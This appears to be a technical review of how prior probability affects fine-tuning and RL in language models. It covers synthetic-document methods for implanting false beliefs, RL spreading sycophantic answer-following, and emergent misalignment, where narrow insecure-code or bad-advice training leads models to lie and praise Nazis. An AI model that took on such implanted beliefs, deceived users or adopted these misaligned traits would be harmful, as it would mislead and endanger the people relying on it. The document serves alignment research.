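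A LoRA adapter with too low a rank can make a behavior look easier to learn than it is. Suppose full fine-tuning lowers the loss from 2.7 to 0.5 nats, while a very small adapter gets stuck at 1.5. If t is 500 in both cases, the area between the loss curve and each run's own floor is 1,100 nats for full fine-tuning and 600 for the adapter. The adapter's area is smaller because it learned less. Measuring both areas from the lower floor avoids this error.

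A model usually needs more examples to fit varied data, but it also learns more from them. If a thousand training examples are near-copies of one refusal, the loss falls quickly as the model learns the wording, but the model may still comply with a rephrased request. Some target text is random, so the model cannot learn to predict it. A random eight-digit number at the end of an example adds 8 × ln 10, or 18.4 nats, to the initial loss, and that amount never falls on fresh examples. Researchers can remove it by subtracting the loss floor, which is the loss that remains after the model has learned everything predictable. But if they train on the same examples repeatedly, the model memorizes the digits, and the falling loss looks like progress on the behavior.

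Training history matters too, since a model that has lost a behavior can relearn it faster than its current p suggests.

### What pretraining is worth in examples

Learning cost can also show how much pretraining helps. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much more fine-tuning data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss without any pretraining. They found that when fine-tuning data is scarce, this "effective data transferred", D_T, follows a power law:

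D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters outside the embedding layers, and k, α and β are fitted constants. If D_F is one million tokens and D_T is nine million, pretraining has multiplied the effective data by ten. Hernandez and colleagues believed the exponents reflect how general the model is and how close the pretraining text is to the fine-tuning text. Like KL, this closeness depends on direction, so pretraining on English might help with code more than pretraining on code helps with English.

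*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different law that includes the amount of pretraining. With P for the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f for the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters for fitted constants, it is

loss = E + (G + A × P^−c) × f^−d

More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G, so G measures the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce. Compared with training from scratch, pretraining lowers the loss by at most as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by ((G + A)/G)^(1/d) would. With G = 1, A = 9 and d = 0.5, that limit is a factor of 100. A large G would strongly suggest that a behavior lies far from what pretraining teaches, but both laws describe whole kinds of text, and fitting G for a single behavior would take many training runs.

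### Why rare behaviors stall in RL

A model with one parameter shows why rarity matters much more in RL than in SFT. Let θ be the log-odds of a behavior with probability p, and let training follow the gradient with respect to θ. SFT on examples of the behavior raises ln p, whose gradient is 1 − p. RL with a reward of 1 for the behavior raises p, whose gradient is p(1 − p). The RL gradient has an extra factor of p because only a fraction p of the responses earns the reward. The table gives the training time each method needs to raise p to 50%, in the same arbitrary units.

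| Starting p | Surprisal (nats) | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 1,000,027 |

The number of examples SFT needs grows with the behavior's surprisal, while the number of samples RL needs grows with 1/p. Real networks share parameters between behaviors, so they won't follow either column closely. One test of the SFT column is the number of documents needed to implant an implausible fact. But the difference in growth still explains how a behavior that is easy to teach by example can be hopeless to teach by reward.

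Sampling makes unlikely behaviors even harder to learn. If each response succeeds with probability p, the first success takes about 1/p responses on average. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. At p = 0.001, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no successes, so they provide no training signal for the behavior.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes an RL run needs to learn a behavior. The researchers trained small GPT models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, so they knew how common each behavior was in the training data. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. In a few games, the key never works and only a hammer opens the chest. After two failures with a reliable kind of key, the better choice is to switch to the hammer. The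 researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one of every 232 or less often. RL also reduced the base models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. RL can therefore make a useful behavior rarer if it starts out too rare, even when the reward favors it.

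The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, computed from the base model before RL, predicted which runs would succeed. One run in ten learned the switch when this number was about 10, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Extra successes within a group added little, so with the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before, and the predicted number was 15.1.

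If the threshold of 35 held for a language model sampling groups of 16, a behavior with p = 0.001 would need about 35,000 responses for an even chance of being learned, and one with p = 0.000001 would need 35 million. These figures are rough because the threshold varied with the learning rate, optimizer and model size, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

The experiment also complicates the choice of p. It covered nine pairs of obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the pairs and 53 for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. RL reinforced a general habit of trying something else after a failure. The number of examples needed to teach a behavior may therefore depend on how common the broader habit is,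 even if the specific behavior never appears.

### Getting the first successes

A little SFT before RL can remove most of the wait for a first success. Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to 1% requires a KL of just 0.08 nats, out of the 12.9 needed to reach 95%, but it cuts the expected number of samples to a first success by a factor of 10,000.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the idea on synthetic tasks with three small language models. Some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step of a task when asked for each separately, but did not improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions gave RL something to reinforce, and large gains followed.

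More SFT isn't always better. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which checkpoints that scored higher after SFT sometimes ended up weaker after the same RL. This may be because SFT can make a model's attempts at a problem too similar, so that they all succeed or all fail. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) recommends choosing varied solutions for the SFT stage and attributes the benefit to prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail. It measured those mixed results in one model on 64 math prompts, and says the causal link still needs testing.

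Partial rewards replace one rare success with several more common ones. If a task has five steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts. With a reward for each correct step, it can learn the first step from about one attempt in ten. This is probably why partial credit helped so much in Clay and colleagues' movie-quotation experiment. However, the model can also learn to collect the partial rewards without finishing the task.

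The developer can also put hints in the prompt. If the prompt contains the first four steps, the model completes the task 10% of the time, and the developer can give fewer steps as it improves. A model that succeeds with a hint may still fail without one, so the developer has to remove the hints before training ends.

### Does RL create new abilities?

If RL can reinforce only what a model already produces, it may be unable to teach anything the base model couldn't do with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained for 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 competition math problems. The table gives their results in percent.

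| Problems | pass@1, base | pass@1, after RL | pass@256, base | pass@256, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training set | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, test set | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

RL made single attempts much more reliable but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Pass@256 depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so raising its success rate to 90% barely changes the score. Lowering the rate from 2% to 0.1% cuts that chance to 23%.

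The pattern also appeared in larger models, in coding and in math problems with images. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's score, since a hand check of the hardest problems it solved found valid reasoning for five of six. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) to RL didn't preserve the range of problems the base model could solve. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Unlike RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k.

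Some later work supports the view that RL mostly makes likely solutions likelier. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment by Karan and Du that came close to GRPO's results on MATH500 without any training. They raised the base model's probabilities to a power, which favors responses that are already likely, and sampled from the resulting distribution.

The main reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* describes their recipe as more steps, a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Its own shorter run showed no such gain. Of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 in 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19. The developers canceled a planned longer run because of this result, so they didn't test the *ProRL* claim about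 prolonged RL.

Tasks in which a model acts over many steps give stronger evidence of expansion. *KARL* (2026), which used RL to train agents that search for information, reports that the best score among k attempts rose for every k tested, and that the trained model solved prompts it had never solved before. Qu describes a cleaner experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model separate functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine them, and the skill transferred to new settings. The starting point may also matter. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could raise pass@k at high k, while SFT followed by RL narrowed the model's range.

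Some of the apparent expansion in what a model can solve after RL disappears when the base model gets more attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 121 problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. With 56 more samples, the base model solved 87 of them. After further checks, only three of the 121 remained as real gains in physics.

Every solution has some probability under the base model, so the testable question is whether RL makes a solution reliable that the base model wouldn't find within a realistic number of attempts. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL amplifies them. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, RL can produce something new if some attempts succeed during training. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

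That account fits the evidence in 2026 better than either extreme. On math problems with a single answer, most of the measured gains come from solutions the base model could already find. There is good but less extensive evidence that training expands what a model can do on combinations of skills and long agent tasks. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and presented their result as a limit of the RL methods of the time. The puzzle experiments also suggest that this limit may not be permanent, since a behavior that looked impossible to discover needed only four to eight times more training.

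### Which traits spread during RL

RL also changes behaviors that nobody rewards. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it in different RL pipelines. They argue that developers need to know which pressures spread misaligned traits before they can address the root cause. They also argue that measurements would help test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

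Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a similar account that makes the role of starting frequency easy to see. Let s be 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency is exactly

change = Cov(ω, s)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait with frequency p, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ is the average ω among responses with the trait and w₀ is the average among the rest. If w₁ − w₀ is 0.1, a trait at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points in one update, a trait at 0.1% gains 0.01 points, and a trait that no response shows can't spread.

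A rare trait with a steady advantage would still catch up eventually, since its frequency would grow by about the same factor at each update. But in RL, a rare trait's advantage tends to be small, because few sampled responses can reinforce it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the suggestion had spread because it often coincided with being right. The equation tracked the rise closely, but this is weak evidence that it can predict behavior, because it is an identity and needs ω, which is known only after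 each update. It can show why a trait spread but can't by itself forecast which trait will spread.

Forecasts need a model of how ω arises. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the behaviors a model starts with shape what RL reinforces. This would make pretraining, midtraining and early SFT important for alignment even if heavy RL follows. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, suggests that variety in training can offset a low starting frequency, because success in any environment can reinforce reasoning about how to earn reward (reward-seeking), while a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there. In that model, the boundary at which reward-seeking prevails over such tricks is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the prior probability of reward-seeking requires the variety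 of training to grow by a constant factor.

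## Implanted false facts, from plausible to absurd

Behaviors close to a base model's prior are hard to compare with distant ones when each behavior needs its own kind of training and its own test. False facts mostly avoid this problem because researchers can use one method to train a model to treat each of many false claims as true, including some it already found plausible and others it found absurd. If the training works better for the plausible claims, the likely reason is their higher prior probability.

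Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts into four classes by how hard they expected it would be to implant each one.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
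|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in early 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Absurd ("egregious") falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

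The reference model here is a chat model, not a base model. Chat training probably changes a model's factual knowledge much less than its refusals, so this choice should matter less for implanted facts than for safety behavior.

### Making the documents and measuring belief

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model used the description to list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and generate ideas for individual documents. It then wrote and revised the documents, producing 40,000 of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. The tag and the web texts made the trained model less likely to bring up the fact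 in unrelated conversations.

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth" by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenges, and whether the model's activations represent it as they represent true statements.

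The tests of whether the model used a false fact never mentioned that fact. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. After SDF, the model usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, unless the fact was absurd. A persuasive system prompt worked about as well. AlphaEdit, which rewrites individual associations in a model's weights, mostly failed.

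### How many documents a false fact takes

Slocum and colleagues also trained on smaller sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The false fact typically began to appear in the model's answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the model gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle falsehoods and events dated before its knowledge cutoff. For absurd facts, the results kept improving up to 40,000 documents.

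Implanting absurd facts also required more varied documents. With the number of training steps fixed, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents for the more plausible facts, repeating each one many times, without weakening the effect. For one absurd fact, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers to open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

More distant facts therefore took more training, as the simple model of SFT in the previous section predicts. But each dataset was four or five times the size of the one before, and these steps are too coarse to show whether the training needed grows in proportion to surprisal or faster. The number of documents is also a poor measure of the amount of training. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports good results with about 9,600 documents, but these averaged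 2,100 tokens each, so the total was again about 20 million tokens.

Slocum and colleagues also tried beginning every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on the others. In another test, they trained the model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the fact was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answer for any of the four classes of fact. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers.

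Real facts show a similar difference in how much training they need. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a PaLM 2 base model on questions such as where a town is or who founded a company. They first asked the base model each question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed an answer as unknown if the model never produced it. Most of these attempts used a temperature of 0.5, so the count doesn't directly estimate p. The model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the answers in both groups.

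However, unknown and absurd answers have low probability for different reasons. The model spreads its guesses over many possibilities when it doesn't know the answer, but it rejects an absurd answer because it is confident of a different one. If p is the same, the minimum KL is the same, but neither study tests whether the amount of training needed is also the same. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they suspected that a model might learn them differently.

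### Predicting success from the prior

The four classes depend on the researchers' judgment of what is absurd. Slocum and colleagues also tried two measures taken from the model before training. First, they asked the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. Second, they gave it multiple-choice questions with one option that fit the truth and one that fit the false fact, normalized its probabilities for the two options, and averaged the log-probability of the false one.

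Across the 24 facts, the log-probability was better than the model's own ratings at predicting how often the trained model's answers agreed with the false fact. The log-probability had an r² near 0.6 on most measures, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. A model's rating of a claim may therefore be a poor substitute for the probability it gives that claim.

This measure is closely related to the minimum KL. If the false option starts with 2% of the probability that the model gives to the two options together, raising its share to 95% requires at least 3.5 nats. If it starts with 40%, the minimum is only 0.7 nats. These figures apply to the quiz, not to the training documents or open-ended answers, which makes the prediction's success more impressive.

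However, some of that success would occur without any learning, because a model that already prefers the false answer will score well after training anyway. This preference was common for events after the training data ended, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was that the event hadn't happened. Predicting how much the score improves after training on a fixed number of documents would be a stronger test. With only 24 facts, a few unusual ones could also change the r² considerably.

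*What happens when you train models on false facts* shows how much claims within a single class can differ. It trained Llama 3 8B on three claims from the absurd class and used a probe on the model's activations to estimate the probability the model assigned to each being true.

| Claim | Probability before SDF | Probability after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking a cake | 0.09 | 0.47 |
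| The results of calculations depend on where one is | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The model assigned a fairly high probability to the supposedly absurd claim about a dwarf planet from the start. The claim with the lowest prior also ended lowest, which fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, but it had fewer training documents than the others (40,000, compared with 60,000 or 80,000).

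The post concludes that strong priors offer little protection. Its experiments tested statements that would become more likely if the implanted claim were true, such as that schools had updated their science lessons, and those with the lowest priors rose the most. But if training pushes all such statements toward a similar level, those that start lowest have to rise the most. The result shows that statements with low priors can rise a lot, but not that raising them takes less training.

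### Scrutiny and debate

Slocum and colleagues tested brittleness by challenging the trained models. In one test, a system prompt told the model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

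Most facts implanted by SDF held up in all three tests, and the trained models often tried to persuade Claude instead. The absurd facts held up less well. After training on the claim about gravity, the model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify that law as false when asked to critique a text.

A fair test of brittleness needs facts that start from the same rate. Here, some absurd facts were less firmly implanted to begin with, so part of the difference may come from incomplete training. The gravity example is better evidence, since the model reliably used the law in one setting and rejected it in another.

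More reasoning did little to weaken belief in the implanted facts. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The rate of false answers didn't consistently fall. The model switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of its reasoning traces, usually to the true claim when the implanted fact was absurd and to the false one when it was more plausible. This could change if developers begin training models to treat recalled facts as possibly wrong.

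### Do implanted facts look true inside the model?

A model might assert a false claim while its activations still represent the claim as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard linear truth probe on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts outside the absurd class, the probe classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But results were similar when the false claim was only in the system prompt, and models readily abandoned prompted claims under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep change.

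A second test used adversarial probes, whose training data included implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

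These probes correctly classified the subtle and absurd falsehoods as false. They failed on all the false events dated after the training cutoff and on three of the five dated before it. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish those events from true ones, so for the most plausible claims, SDF produced something very close to ordinary knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may detect an implanted fact even if the model doesn't "disbelieve" it. They found that one adversarial probe relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web text did, and the probe may have been detecting that difference.

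### Putting the false fact in the prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every fact, while prompting requires none, but a prompted model gives up the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts for each fact and kept the best, yet prompting still did far worse than SDF under scrutiny and in debate. Adding the prompt to a model already trained with SDF didn't reliably help, and it made the results for absurd facts worse.

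Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined the two methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact inside a special tag in the system prompt. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested the model on it. The model succeeded only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

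The combined method came close to ordinary SDF on questions about a fact's consequences, but it was weaker when a user pushed back. Absurd facts again did badly, and so did events after the end of the training data, which are the easiest facts to implant with ordinary SDF. Nothing in the training data about such events contradicts the prompt or supports it, so the model tends to cite the prompt. How well a prior predicts success therefore depends on the measure of success used.

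Sutradhar and Roger also used RL to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the success rate, but it rewarded nearly the same behavior that the rate measures. As a separate check, they translated the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in both trained versions. This is better evidence than the answers alone, although the absence of these terms doesn't prove that the model treats the fact as true.

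### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

Researchers often find that a model answers direct questions in line with an implanted fact but ignores the fact during a task. Højmark and Scheurer, who use SDF to test models' alignment, describe this as one of their biggest difficulties. Slocum and colleagues had added the tag and the web texts to stop the facts from coming up too often. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use the facts more often by dropping the tag and, in some experiments, the web texts. Writing documents closer to the test also helped. For example, if the task was to rewrite code in a certain language, documents about a regulation worked better when they discussed that language.

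Results for false facts may not carry over to values. Developers have used synthetic documents to shape a model's traits, as *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* did with Gemini 3 Flash. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the model's answers to closely related questions but not its behavior on other tasks, so a model can learn the facts behind a value judgment without acting on that judgment. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions did affect a later task.

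### Spillover into unrelated text

Learning an unlikely fact can also affect unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text, about hurricanes, ended by linking joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers called this priming and measured it as

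priming = average of (keyword's probability after training / keyword's probability before training)

where the average is over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about color.

A separate model was trained on each text, and eight measurements taken before training were compared as predictors of priming. The best predictor was the probability of the keyword given the words before it in the training text. Training caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 (a surprisal above 6.9 nats), and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after just three presentations of a text. It also held among texts with the same keyword, so it can't be explained by the rarity of the keywords alone.

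To test whether the low probability was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising but kept the meaning. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. How a text distributes its surprisal can therefore matter as much as the total. For example, a keyword with a probability of 0.00001 has a surprisal of 11.5 nats, but spreading that evenly over three words would leave each with 3.8 nats, well below the threshold.

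The researchers couldn't explain why priming happens. A less likely keyword may simply require a larger change to learn. Priming rose with memorization of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorization mostly intact, so the model could learn the text without most of the priming.

Gekhman and colleagues found a different kind of damage. When they trained a model only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. When they trained only on well-known facts, it stayed above 98%. The model trained on unknown facts probably learned to give answers it had no basis for. Results from replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" support this explanation. In a dataset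 where half the facts were unknown, longer training reduced overall accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. With the replacement, accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed at 61.8%.

SDF has its own side effects. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random text after training, while those from Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Scores on general benchmarks also fell for some of their models. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, but the model trained on many facts in the prompt kept most of this ability.

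### Removing an implanted fact

Testing an implanted fact with scrutiny and debate doesn't show how much further training it would take to remove it. There is very little direct evidence on this, and the closest work studies methods that edit a model's weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later fine-tuning on unrelated data could undo such edits, like one that made a model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits made with AlphaEdit were easier to remove than those made with MEMIT, an older method. AlphaEdit also did badly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, so its edits are a poor guide to how well facts implanted by SDF would survive further training.

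Whether absurd facts are easier to remove than plausible ones is still an open question. To test this, one could implant facts from all four classes to the same level and count how many truthful documents it takes to remove each one. Le-Cascarino's course project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, tried something similar, using one phase of training to insert false claims and a second to reverse them. But it used only 34 questions and grouped them by theme and document style, not by how plausible the claims were to begin with.

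## Why training on narrow bad advice produces broad misalignment

Learning an unlikely fact can change a model's answers to other questions on the same theme, but training on bad behavior can also change its answers on unrelated topics. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled the coding data.

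A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data in at least two ways. It could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, or a broad one, behaving badly everywhere. The narrow solution changes fewer of the model's responses, yet ordinary training produces the broad one.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda trained both solutions and compared them. They started from a chat model, so they measured all distances from that model rather than from a base model. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

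Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't produce the narrow solution. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one-sixth of the examples were bad. General misalignment fell to 0% only when the bad advice was diluted twelve to one, and at that ratio the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a KL term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL from the chat model on other domains

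For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as parallel questions in domains such as finance, each with a good and a bad answer. The penalty kept the model's predictions on these texts close to the chat model's. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists and isn't hard to represent, since a single vector added to the activations at one layer was enough, as were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and 32.

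With a smaller λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the broad direction, but the penalty had kept the change too small to show in their answers.

### Efficiency and stability

The researchers defined an efficient solution as one that reaches a low loss with a small weight change. They rescaled each trained adapter to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's.

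To measure stability, they added noise to the adapters:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

x is the trained vector or matrix, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. As ε increased, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three setups. The narrow behavior was more brittle in this sense, although the test measured loss on the training data, not how often the model gave bad advice.

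A higher loss for the narrow solution is weak evidence by itself, because the KL penalty competes with fitting the medical data. The better evidence came from removing the penalty. When the researchers started from the narrow solution and continued training on the medical examples alone, both the vector and the adapters moved to the broad solution. (The reverse also worked. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow.)

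It is still odd that a model that behaves badly everywhere is better at giving bad medical advice. One possible explanation is that the narrow solution has to detect medical questions, and the cross-entropy loss is very high on the few it misses. Suppose a narrow model gives the target answer a probability of 0.6 when it detects the topic, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.83 nats. A broad model that always gives the target a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69 nats, although it does worse on 95% of the examples. But language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a narrow model could treat doubtful cases as medical, so it might rarely miss one. Another possibility is that a change that applies everywhere is easier to learn because it doesn't need to connect the behavior to a topic.

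### The easier solution had the larger KL

The broad solution had about twice the KL divergence from the chat model that the narrow one had, on both general and medical questions. The difference on general questions is expected, because the penalty held the narrow model's KL down outside medicine. The difference on medical questions is more surprising, because both models gave bad medical advice at similar rates. The minimum KL for that behavior was therefore about the same, and nearly all of the difference must be surplus above that minimum. The researchers suggest that misalignment is so well represented in the model that a change along its direction has unusually large effects on later computation.

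In weight norm, the broad solution is closer to the chat model than the narrow solution is, but in KL it is further away. Weight norm better predicted which solution training would find here, so a larger KL doesn't mean that a change was harder to learn.

The training data require bad advice only on medical prompts. Of the models that fit the data, the one with the lowest KL from the base model would therefore leave its answers to all other prompts unchanged, so minimum KL doesn't predict broad misalignment. Ordinary SFT has no term that favors this narrow solution, and training reached it only with a KL penalty.

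It may be more useful to think of the prior as covering rules as well as responses. Suppose that, before training, the rule "give harmful answers" is 1,000 times as probable as "give harmful answers about medicine only". Medical examples fit both rules equally well, so no number of them changes that ratio. This would explain why the model learns the broad rule despite its larger KL. However, a few good answers about finance should then rule out the broad rule, and in the experiments even five good examples for every bad one did not. How easily the weights can implement each rule probably matters as well.

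### What the original model reveals

If pretraining makes the broad solution easy to reach, the original model might contain signs of which questions the fine-tuned model will answer harmfully. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, which they fine-tuned on datasets such as insecure code or risky financial advice. They ran each test question through the original model, projected the activations onto 150 random directions, and used the squared projections to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

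The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation across questions. Activations from the base model worked about as well as those from the chat model, so much of the useful information was present before chat training. The base model's own behavior was less predictive. Across questions, its harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned model, which corresponds to 9% of the variation.

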